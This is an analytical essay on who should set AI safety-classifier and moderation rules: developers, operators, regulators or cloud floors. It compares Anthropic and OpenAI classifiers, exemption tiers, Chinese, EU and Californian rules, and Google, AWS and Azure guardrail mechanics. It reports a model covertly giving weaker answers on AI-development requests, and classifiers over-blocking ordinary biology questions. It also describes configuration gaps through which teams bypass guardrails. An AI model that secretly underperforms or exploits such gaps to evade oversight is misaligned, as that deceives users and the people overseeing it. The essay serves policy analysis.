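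Google's service for larger companies, formerly Vertex AI and now part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, can take severity into account. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes two filters on this service that customers can't configure, one for child sexual abuse material and one for personally identifiable information. Most people would accept the first without exceptions, because hardly any business has a legitimate need for such material. The second also protects outsiders, but it blocks responses that risk exposing account numbers or national IDs, and a bank's assistant may have a good reason to show a customer her own account number.

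Any customer can turn off a category in Google's adjustable filter, but this also stops the scores. Only some customers can use the setting that returns scores without blocking anything, which an operator would want if it planned to apply its own policy to those scores. However, Google doesn't update the adjustable filter for a model version it has already released, so an operator's chosen threshold works the same way until the operator changes models.

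### Classifiers that customers can't edit

For the gravest risks, Anthropic runs its own monitors over customers' requests and chooses the policy, the boundary and the action taken. Its biology classifiers are smaller AI systems that detect when someone gives Fable 5 a restricted task or when the model produces something harmful. If a classifier detects either, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology, and tells the user.

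The policy is a set of rules that Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution. To revise it in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's staff first rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses, then asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests and dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm. Because Anthropic trains the rules into the classifier, an operator can't edit them as it could edit a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard.

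Anthropic also adds a safety margin by setting the classifier to block some requests that are very probably harmless, which makes it less likely to miss a dangerous one. At launch, this margin covered almost all of biology.

OpenAI has run similar monitors for cyberattacks since at least February 2026, when its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) told customers that classifiers would look for suspicious activity. It warned that the classifiers might interfere with the work of programmers and security professionals during calibration.

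### Exemptions for vetted customers

Defenders and attackers can send identical requests. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from someone who wants to repair the code or someone who wants to break into it. A classifier that reads only the text can't tell the two apart, so OpenAI and Anthropic check the customer before relaxing the classifier. The tiers in the table come from the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and from OpenAI's description of Daybreak, its suite of security products.

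| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Anthropic, usually within two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
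| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | OpenAI |

Anthropic bans some activity in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage. An exemption from the cyber safeguards leaves the biology safeguards in place. Activity therefore falls into three levels: what anyone may do, what only vetted customers may do, and what nobody may do.

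The application rules make some allowance for small firms. A testing company without major accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has at least two certified testers, publishes information about its services and supplies evidence of recent work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. That is much more useful than the one-word reason Microsoft gave Andy Bell for rejecting his request for modified Azure filters.

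Both companies grant exemptions mainly for a customer's own security work. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a customer sells, and doesn't yet accept applications for products in which the buyer can prompt the model. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak customers extend their access to outside users, and refers those who want to do so to a separate partner programme. So a startup that sells a security chatbot can't simply pass its exemption on to the chatbot's users.

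Exempting a customer from the monitor doesn't always change much. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 percent of them under the standard safeguards. It completed 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI described in August 2026 as removing the system-level guardrails. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 percent. On these requests, nearly all refusals came from the model's training, which neither the operator nor the monitor can change. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself and chose unusually aggressive requests, so the monitor may matter much more in ordinary defensive work.

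Biology has its own access schemes. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can buy Fable, but Mythos is available only to customers in the company's trusted-access programmes. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life-sciences model, to eligible organisations, and has done so worldwide since September 2026, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

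### A developer's own interests

A developer can block too much, the opposite of a careless operator's mistake. Between Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026 and the revision of 7 August, even people trying to understand a lab result could be switched to the weaker model. The revision reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests, which suggests that better rules could have prevented most of the earlier ones. Until then, operators could not make that correction for their own patients or pupils. Professional biology and drug development still trigger the fallback.

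Anthropic argues that it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, and that misuse could be catastrophic. Users also got a reply from a capable older model, which inconveniences them less than a flat refusal. A developer that annoys its customers also has a commercial reason to improve. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, publicly called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

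Customers' annoyance is a weaker check when a restriction also hampers the developer's competitors. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model secretly gave weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 percent of traffic and argued that it avoided helping the actors most willing to break its terms. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while "sabotaging" that of others.

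Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible, but didn't remove it. According to *Anthropic reverses course on hidden AI restrictions following developer backlash*, programs that call the model now receive a reason for the refusal, and ordinary users can see when the system switches to an older model.

Anthropic may sincerely believe that the restriction protects the public, but it would have a reason to want the restriction even if it didn't. The same is true of biology, to a lesser degree. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results the company obtained with its Mythos and Opus models while life-science research tasks were blocked in its most capable model. The company had good reasons to test its own systems, and it promised an access programme for scientists, but it was still able to do work that its customers couldn't.

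The argument from harm to outsiders justifies only some of the categories a developer might like to fix. It is strongest for child abuse material, where the developer gains only a clean reputation from the block. It is much weaker where the developer competes with the people it blocks, and someone else should approve the restriction in those cases.

### Rules that customers can't read

An operator can read its own policy, but Google's three guides give different accounts of the fixed layer. One lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and weapons as examples, another mentions only child safety, and the guide for large companies lists child abuse material and personal information. None gives full definitions or explains whether the protections against weapons and cyberattacks come from a separate monitor or from the model's training. Anthropic described how it rewrote the constitution of its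 biology classifier, but its announcement doesn't include the text, so a scientist whose request is blocked can't check whether the classifier applied the rule correctly.

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some of this secret, since a precise account of the boundary would also help people who want to stay just inside it. But they don't need to hide everything. Anthropic already publishes the activities it bans in every cyber tier. A developer could also publish its category definitions, how often harmless requests trigger each category, and how customers can appeal, while keeping detailed examples and thresholds private.

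The dispute over Fable 5 is decent evidence that publication works. Critics learned of the hidden restriction from Anthropic's safety documentation, and their protests changed the policy almost immediately. But the restriction was disclosed in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and the people it affected were AI researchers with large audiences. A small clinic that found a similar paragraph about medical questions would have had far less influence.

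### Control over the exemptions

Giving one company the power to decide who may use a dangerous capability is itself a risk. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Past coup plotters needed many people to cooperate, and AI systems could replace some of those people. One danger they identify is that a few people might gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

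A developer's control over its monitors could create that kind of exclusivity. Even when "nobody" is supposed to be able to switch off a setting, the developer can usually still do so for itself or its allies. Exemptions make fixed settings tolerable for legitimate users, but they also make this problem worse. If Anthropic blocked a capability for everyone, including its own staff, nobody would gain an advantage from the monitor, but if it can exempt some people and refuse others, it decides who gets that advantage.

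Anthropic's rules let it narrow or withdraw a customer's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists grounds for refusing an organisation, including the legal environment it works in and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions may reduce the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe, but they still depend on Anthropic's judgment. Anthropic shares the review for Specialized Access with the US government, so it no longer decides alone, but the other party is the most powerful state in the world.

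Operator control wouldn't solve this problem either, because some operators are governments. Settings fixed by the developer can in principle restrain them, and OpenAI kept control of its safety stack, the combined safeguards around its models, in its agreement with the Pentagon. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for preventing developers from using their control unobserved than for giving that control to operators.

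### What an outside auditor could check

An auditor could read the unpublished rules under a confidentiality agreement and test them without revealing the boundary. Over-blocking is fairly easy to measure. If the auditor drew 400 blocked requests at random and judged 80 harmless, the true share would probably be between 16 and 24 percent. Missed violations are harder to count, because a random sample of allowed requests would contain very few. The auditor could also inspect the list of exemptions, compare the reasons for similar decisions, and check what the developer allows its own staff to do.

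Some outside testing already happens. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government institutes in the United States and Britain examined several versions of the company's classifiers before release. The institutes were looking for vulnerabilities, which is a different task from judging whether a category is too broad or whether Anthropic grants exemptions fairly.

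The evidence behind a fixed block also needs checking. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Mythos 5.1, notes that the company relied largely on subjective evidence and disclosed no independent assessment of these risks, though it let third parties review several others. The reviewers want the public to know how dangerous the model is. An independent assessment would also help scientists who consider the biology block excessive, because they now have to take the developer's word for the danger that justifies the block.

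The two government institutes test the classifiers under agreements with Anthropic. An auditor who found a category too broad, or an exemption unfair, could publish that finding but couldn't make the company change the setting.

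## The case for regulators and standards bodies setting the rules

Unlike an auditor, a regulator can fine a company that refuses to change a setting. People who want regulators involved point out that operators and developers both make money from the system the monitor interrupts, and that neither bears the full harm of a missed crisis. A body outside both companies should therefore define at least some of the monitor's categories and set a minimum strictness that both companies must meet.

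A legal duty also reaches operators that a developer can't control because they run their own copy of a model or have moved to a laxer supplier. Like a developer's fixed settings, it protects careful companies from laxer competitors, and it can cover developers too. OpenAI and Pinterest publicly supported Adam's Law on the day California's governor signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), although the law is named after a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his death. Their support may be sincere, but large companies can also absorb compliance costs that would strain a startup.

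Outside bodies vary widely in how much they control. China fixes categories and numerical targets, while the European Union bans certain outcomes and divides the work of preventing them between companies. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a list of hazards that anyone may adopt or ignore.

### China's categories and pass marks

The Chinese standards committee TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in February 2024. The document set the standard for the security assessment that China's generative AI rules require, according to SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European organisations. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025.

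The new standard places its duties on the "service provider". The term covers both companies that offer the public a chatbot and companies that sell access to a model through an API, so in China both Fernway and its developer would probably have to comply.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to promoting pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The remaining two, inaccurate content and unreliable content, apply to sensitive services such as psychological counselling.

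An appendix then sets minimum sizes for the materials used to assess a service:

| Material | Minimum size | Updated at least |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords, including 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each type of discrimination | Weekly |
| Test questions on the 31 risks | 2,000, including 50 for each core-values or discrimination risk and 20 for each other risk | Monthly |
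| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly |

To pass, a model must give answers free of all 31 risks to at least 90 percent of the sampled test questions. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 90 percent rule is in the main text, while the refusal limits and the sizes in the table are in an appendix marked "for reference". The whole standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the process Chinese authorities use to register and test AI services. Its English translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

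The 90 percent rule tests the model's answers before any filter changes them, so it doesn't measure the monitor. Separate monitoring rules require the company to check users' messages with keywords, classifiers or other means, announce that it will suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" content, and employ enough staff to watch over the service. The company still chooses the classifier, its threshold and the number of offences that leads to a suspension.

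Self-harm isn't named among the 31 risks. The closest is endangering someone's physical or mental health, which requires only 20 of the 2,000 test questions. If Fernway's chatbot failed all 20 and passed everything else, it would score 99 percent. A chatbot can therefore meet a single pass mark across all categories while failing one of them completely, so a regulator worried about suicide would need a separate pass mark for it.

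### Europe's duties and bans

The EU's AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Four articles matter most for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants:

- **Article 13** requires the provider to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how people should oversee it.
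- **Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it.
- **Article 25** turns a deployer into a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.
- **Article 26** requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

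An employer that switched off a monitor against the provider's instructions would breach Article 26, and might have changed the system enough to count as its provider. The provider thus decides, through its instructions, how much of the monitor a deployer may adjust. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They will also do little for Fernway's users, since companion chatbots aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

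The Act also bans some practices, and in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or to show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

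A provider breaks the bans if it sells a system made to produce such material. It also breaks them if its system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and people could foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from it without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce the material. A studio that uses a badly protected image generator for ordinary artwork does not break the bans, even if the generator produces a forbidden picture by accident.

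The binding text doesn't list the safeguards, but an explanatory recital suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts while the system runs, classifying and filtering content, restricting usage, detecting abuse and acting on reports. A provider needn't adopt every one. Its safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when people make foreseeable attempts to get around them. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. The regulation sets no minimum catch rate or threshold, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 could become inadequate as better ones appear.

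Suppose Fernway lets its chatbot make pictures from photographs that users upload. Fernway would probably count as a provider, because it sells the product under its own name. It could still offer explicit pictures of an invented adult character, since the first ban protects only identifiable people. But it would have to stop a user from uploading an adult colleague's photograph and asking for a nude. A classifier can't determine from the picture whether the colleague consented, so Fernway would need a reliable way to collect proof of consent or would have to block explicit pictures of real people. The bans don't require Fernway to do anything about the message "I keep thinking it would be easier not to wake up".

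### MLCommons's voluntary list

Meta took 13 of Llama Guard 4's 14 categories from the MLCommons hazard taxonomy and added one for the abuse of code interpreters. A company that downloads Llama Guard therefore starts with definitions that Meta didn't write alone. Shared definitions also make products easier to compare. MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark tests chatbots on prompts their developers haven't seen and grades the responses from "Poor" to "Excellent".

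Fernway can still delete the self-harm category, since nobody has to use the MLCommons list. A voluntary standard gains some force when customers ask for it in contracts, or when a court treats it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Neither helps much if Fernway's customers are individual users who have never heard of MLCommons.

The consortium is also partly inside the industry, since its members include Meta, Google and Nvidia. Government standards can have the same problem. The organisations that drafted GB/T 45654-2025 include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which runs a companion app. Companies bring engineering knowledge that officials lack, but they have a reason to prefer tests that their products already pass.

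### California's crisis protocol

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, addresses Fernway's main problem. It forbids an operator to let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

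SB 243 doesn't define suicidal ideation, but like some other state laws, it requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring it. The Columbia scale, a widely used clinical questionnaire, begins by asking whether the person has wished to be dead or to fall asleep and not wake up. Fernway's user typed nearly the same thing, so Fernway would find it hard to defend a policy that lists passive wishes to die as safe, even though there is no accepted method for measuring suicidal ideation in chatbot conversations.

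SB 243 sets no limit on how many crises the monitor may miss. The annual reports due from July 2027 must count crisis referrals, but that count is a poor measure of the monitor's quality. If users send 1,000 crisis messages in a year, one monitor might catch 900 of them and wrongly flag 100 other messages, while another catches 200 and wrongly flags 800. Both operators would report 1,000 referrals if every flag produced one.

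An independent auditor could tell these monitors apart. An earlier version of the bill required regular third-party audits and a count of how often the *chatbot* brought up suicide, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Lawmakers replaced the audits with self-reporting. According to a later analysis for the Legislature, the bill lost some support because of this change and new exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

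Adam's Law brings audits back for child safety. The National Law Review reports that existing operators need an initial audit by January 2029 and another every two years. They must send a summary to the state's attorney general and publish a shorter one, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from this until 2032. If Fernway's revenue is below that threshold, the public may learn nothing from its audits before then.

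The four sets of rules leave Fernway with different choices:

| Setting | Chinese standard | EU image bans | MLCommons taxonomy | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 31 fixed risks | Two banned kinds of material | 13, all optional | Suicide and self-harm |
| Definitions | Brief; Fernway writes the working rules | Detailed and binding | Detailed; Fernway can reword them | Fernway, using evidence-based methods |
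| Minimum performance | Numerical pass marks for the model | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards | None | None |
| Monitor's threshold | Fernway | Fernway | Fernway | Fernway |

### Can the rules keep up?

Laws take years to write, while chatbots gain new abilities every few months. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and two years later the EU had to amend it because image generators that undress people had since spread. According to the amending regulation, delays in technical standards for high-risk systems also made compliance harder. In California, SB 243's rules for children had applied for less than a year when legislators voted to replace them.

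A good regulator can separate what changes slowly from what changes quickly. The October 2023 draft of TC260-003 already contained 31 risks in five categories, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, and the 2025 standard still does. The keywords and test questions change weekly or monthly. The EU refers to the "state of the art", which lets the requirement rise without a new law. But the state of the art depends on what companies do, so if they all neglected the same problem, the legal standard wouldn't rise.

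Legislating faster also has drawbacks. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the new European bans are meant to address real harms, but objects that lawmakers rushed them and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. The objection is reasonable, because narrow definitions take time to get right and vague ones encourage companies to block lawful material to be safe. For self-harm, a law could establish the duty to detect crises and let a health agency update the test messages as users' language changes.

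### Censorship by taxonomy

Regulators can use the same powers to make a chatbot respond to a suicidal user and to make it suppress criticism of the government. The Chinese standard's core-values group includes "harming the national image" and undermining social stability. The standard requires at least 50 test questions for each risk in that group, compared with 20 for endangering someone's health. The group also covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit, so officials can extend it without revising the standard.

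Under the limit on refusals, a general-purpose model can't simply decline to answer questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Its answers must still avoid all 31 risks, so the limit doesn't protect free speech. The standard also applies to models that run on a user's own device. These need a security module that reviews the generated content, keeps safety logs and can upload or export them.

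A democratic state can write much narrower rules. The EU's ban on intimate images excludes cartoonish depictions, consensual pictures and medical uses, and the regulation explains why the remaining restriction on expression is proportionate. SB 243 keeps users' personal information out of operators' annual reports. Courts can review both laws, which gives people some protection that the Chinese standard doesn't.

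These limits don't bind a future legislature. If every operator had to load an official policy into a classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard, a government could add a political category by editing one line. Governments can also press for looser settings when they are the customer. The risk of political categories is a good reason to require separate legislation for each new category, prohibit catch-alls, keep the mandatory list short, and leave out subjects such as elections, which the MLCommons taxonomy includes.

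### Test results instead of thresholds

Regulators rarely see an operator's traffic, and scores from different monitors aren't comparable. A law that fixed a threshold would therefore be hard to get right and easy to evade. If a law required companies to flag every message scoring above 0.3, a company could square its scores before applying the threshold. A message that scored 0.5 would then drop to 0.25 and go unflagged, so the company would comply with the law while its monitor caught fewer crises.

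A regulator can avoid this by setting test results and letting the company choose whatever threshold achieves them. Let $r$ be the share of crisis messages that a monitor catches, and $f$ the share of harmless messages that it flags. The regulator could require:

$$r \geq 0.95 \qquad f \leq 0.05$$

The first limit prevents a company from passing by flagging almost nothing, and the second prevents it from passing by flagging everything. Neither share depends on how common crises are in the operator's traffic, as long as the test messages resemble real ones, so the regulator can set both limits without knowing that rate. Bank supervisors take a related approach when they ask banks to justify their alert thresholds instead of choosing the numbers themselves.

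China's two refusal limits have this form, though they apply to the model rather than to a monitor. Both of the products discussed earlier would fail if the limits were applied to the medical tests that Li and colleagues ran on monitors. OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught too few dangerous queries to meet the first limit, and Llama Guard 3 1B blocked too many harmless ones to meet the second. A regulator could learn this without asking either company how it calculates its scores.

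Choosing the numbers still requires judgment. If 1,000 of a million messages on Fernway's service express a crisis, a monitor that just meets both limits will catch 950 of them and flag 49,950 harmless messages. Showing a line of text with a hotline number might be tolerable at that rate, but calling the police wouldn't be. The limit on false alarms should therefore depend on the action that follows a flag, and someone has to decide how many needless interruptions to accept for each additional crisis detected. A public body can at least make that decision openly and hear from people who have been suicidal, whom Fernway has no duty to consult.

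The test also has to be large enough. The Chinese appendix specifies samples of at least 300 questions from each bank for checking refusals. A monitor that catches 93 percent of crisis messages overall has about a 10 percent chance of reaching 95 percent on a sample of 300, but less than a 0.1 percent chance on a sample of 2,000. A company that could keep retaking the smaller test would eventually pass without improving its monitor.

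Small operators may find all this expensive. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the American Innovators Network opposed Adam's Law because of its disproportionate costs for startups, and a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce called its obligations overly prescriptive. But exempting small companies would leave many users unprotected. Another analysis for the California Legislature cites an estimate that more than 100 companion apps are in active use worldwide. A regulator could instead run one shared test and charge operators according to their revenue, which would spare each startup the cost of writing thousands of questions.

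A shared test would also remove a conflict of interest. The Chinese standard doesn't require outsiders to write the test questions, so a company that assesses its own model can choose questions it expects the model to pass. For Fernway's self-harm category, clinicians and people who have used crisis lines could write the test messages, including some that express suicidal thoughts passively, such as a wish not to wake up. The regulator would keep the messages secret and replace any that leaked.

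## The case for operator choice within fixed bounds

A clinic wants to exempt psychiatrists' notes, a developer wants to block weapons work everywhere, and a regulator wants somebody to notice suicidal users. These demands mostly concern different settings, so one monitor could meet all of them if a higher party set limits and the operator chose within them. Cloud companies already sell monitors that work this way. The limit is usually a floor, or minimum strictness.

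The compromise gives each party the decisions it knows enough to make. The higher party only has to list the few things that no operator may allow, so it doesn't have to understand cheating in a game or slang in a companion app. The operator decides everything else and can always be stricter, so a school could choose a much lower threshold than a game studio without asking anyone.

### If either party blocks

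The simplest way to combine two sets of rules is to block content whenever either set blocks it:

| Higher party's rule | Operator's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Block | Blocked |
| Block | Allow | Blocked |
| Allow | Block | Blocked |
| Allow | Allow | Allowed |

Something is blocked if either the higher party or the operator blocks it. The operator can therefore add blocks but cannot remove those set by the higher party.

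Thresholds work the same way if both parties use the same score $s$. Let $t_H$ be the higher party's threshold and $t_O$ the operator's. The monitor blocks content when

$$s > \min(t_H, t_O)$$

If the higher party chooses 0.6, an operator that picks 0.3 gets 0.3, while an operator that picks 0.9 still gets 0.6.

Software can enforce a floor in two ways. It can compare the operator's settings with the floor in advance and reject weaker ones. This works for on/off switches and thresholds, but software can't reliably determine which of two written policies is stricter. One self-harm policy might cover passive wishes to die but exempt fiction, while another covers fiction but exempts passive wishes. Software can also run the operator's monitor alongside one that applies the floor, and block whatever either one blocks. This works with any policy but requires checking everything twice.

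Mistakes also accumulate under this rule. If a company uses three monitors that each wrongly block 2 percent of harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent, together they block $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 5.9 percent, of harmless messages. The total stays at 2 percent only if all three wrongly block the same messages. The person in charge of each monitor may consider 2 percent acceptable without seeing the total.

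The operator also cannot allow content that the floor blocks. A clinic could write "A clinician's record of a risk assessment is safe" into its own policy, but the sentence would have no effect if the floor blocked such records. The exemption has to be in the floor, which is a good reason to keep floors narrow.

### Google's Model Armor

Model Armor is a Google Cloud service that screens prompts sent to AI models and the models' responses. A company's staff save filter settings in a template, and a floor limits how weak a template can be. Each content filter has a confidence level. "Low and above" is the strictest because it flags text even when the filter has little confidence that it is a violation. "High" flags only the clearest cases.

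If Fernway grew to run an adult app and a teenage app, each in its own Google Cloud project, its head office could set a floor of "medium and above" for harassment. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, Model Armor checks every template when someone creates or updates it, and refuses any weaker than the floor. An engineer on the teenage app could save a template with harassment at "low and above" but not one at "high".

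A company can set floors for the whole organisation, for a folder of projects or for a single project. If these floors conflict, the one set at the lowest level applies, even if a higher level's floor is stricter. If the teenage app's project has its own floor of "high", that replaces the head office's "medium and above", and the engineer can save the template that Model Armor previously rejected. A project can also disable the floor it inherits, which leaves it with no minimum.

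Google Cloud gives the example of a folder whose floor requires a filter for malicious links, and a project inside it whose floor requires jailbreak detection. The project's floor takes precedence, so templates in the project must include jailbreak detection. The link filter apparently becomes optional there, even though nobody decided that the project didn't need it.

The head office's floor is therefore binding only if the project's engineers can't change their own floor. According to Google Cloud's reference for programmers, editing a floor requires a specific permission at the level where it is set. If Fernway gives its engineers that permission for their project, they can override the organisation's floor, which is then only a default.

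Templates older than the floor are another gap. Model Armor doesn't check a template again until someone edits it, but Google's Security Command Center reports an old template that is too weak as a high-severity finding. Google Cloud's sample finding lists these differences:

| Filter | Floor | Existing template |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Low and above | Medium and above |
| Harassment | Medium and above | High |
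| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Low and above | High |
| Malicious links | On | Off |

Google Cloud describes no automatic correction, so someone has to read the finding and fix the template. Only customers on the two higher tiers of Security Command Center receive these findings. On a lower tier, a team that wanted to keep a weak template could leave it alone.

A company can also apply the floor directly to traffic with Google's Gemini models, without relying on templates. It then chooses between blocking violations and "inspect only", which detects them but lets them through. Fernway could use inspect-only mode as a trial, counting how many harmless messages a new floor would have blocked and adjusting the floor before turning on blocking. But it would need to turn on logging to see the messages, and nothing would force it to end the trial.

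Model Armor's coverage is also limited. According to Google Cloud's list of integrations, direct enforcement on Gemini covers only non-streaming replies, which arrive whole instead of a few words at a time. Companies can use Model Armor with any model through a separate interface, but there it only detects violations, so a strict template has little effect if the company's own software doesn't act on them.

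### Amazon Bedrock's enforced guardrails

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models through a service called Bedrock. A set of filters on Bedrock is called a guardrail, and it can include content filters, forbidden topics, banned words and checks for personal information. Since 3 April 2026, a company has been able to impose one guardrail on all its AWS accounts, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026).

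The company's administrators create the guardrail in the management account, which controls the others. They save a numbered version, which the other accounts can't alter, and give those accounts permission to use it. Then they write a policy that names this version and attach the policy to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account. The guardrail then applies to Bedrock calls from every account the policy covers.

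Individual accounts can add their own guardrails, and programmers can add another to a particular request. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains that all of them apply at once, and that when two settings cover the same thing, the most restrictive one applies. If Fernway's head office blocked sexual content in every app, the teenage app's team could add a ban on extreme dieting advice but couldn't remove the head office's block. This is the rule in the truth table, and Google treats conflicting floors the opposite way.

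The management account can still leave gaps. It can exclude particular models from enforcement, and a model on both the "include" and "exclude" lists is excluded, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples*. The example there excludes two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and don't write replies. This is sensible because guardrails don't support such models, and calls to them would otherwise fail. But if a chat model were on the exclude list, the guardrail wouldn't protect its users. The guardrail also applies only in the regions where the company sets it up, so an administrator who covered Virginia but forgot Frankfurt would leave the Frankfurt models without it.

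Selective checking creates a subtler gap because the guardrail checks only the parts of a prompt that programmers tag. A programmer could tag a greeting and send the rest of the conversation unchecked. In comprehensive mode, the guardrail ignores the tags and checks everything.

If a prompt has no tags, selective mode checks the whole conversation but none of the standing instructions in the system prompt. For example, the guardrail wouldn't check a line in Fernway's system prompt that said "Never suggest a crisis line, because users leave".

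AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* recommends selective mode for companies that trust their programmers to tag the right text and want to avoid unnecessary checks. It describes comprehensive mode as the safer default, which is clearly the right choice for a floor meant to restrain those same programmers. The difference is easy to miss. In a January 2026 draft of its tutorial, AWS told administrators to choose "ignore" to stop accounts from using tags to bypass the guardrail, but the sample policy contained "honor", which leaves the bypass open.

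Central control also makes mistakes more damaging. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that an incorrect guardrail identifier makes every Bedrock call fail across the accounts the policy covers. For Fernway, one typing error could stop the chatbot in the middle of thousands of conversations. AWS recommends attaching a new policy to a few accounts first.

A firm floor ensures that a filter runs on every covered request, but the filter can still miss harmful content. AWS says that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images.

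### Azure's approval ladder

On Microsoft's Azure, the cloud company itself sets the limit. Azure's filters detect violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and rate each as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Customers choose the lowest severity to block:

| Setting | What Azure blocks | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | Every customer |
| Medium, the default | Medium and high severity | Every customer |
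| High | High severity only | Every customer |
| Annotate only | Nothing, but the software receives the labels | Approved customers |
| Off | Nothing | Approved customers |

Under Microsoft's current guide, from June 2026, customers still need approval to turn these filters off. The "annotate only" rule comes from *Configure content filters*, Microsoft's guide to the older version of the same portal. A customer without approval can therefore choose among three levels, all of which block high-severity content.

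The current guide also seems to label the levels backwards. It calls "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive, although "low" blocks the most content and "high" the least. The explanation beside each label is correct, but a cautious administrator who went by the labels would choose "high", the weakest filter available without approval.

Within Microsoft's limits, the guardrail on an Azure agent (a model that uses tools such as search or email) completely overrides the guardrail on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model's violence filter is set to "high" and the agent's to the stricter "low", with no filter on the agent's use of tools. Azure then applies the "low" setting to the user's messages and the final answer, but doesn't check the tool calls or what the tools return. Whoever configured the model can't assume that its settings also protect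 people who use the agent.

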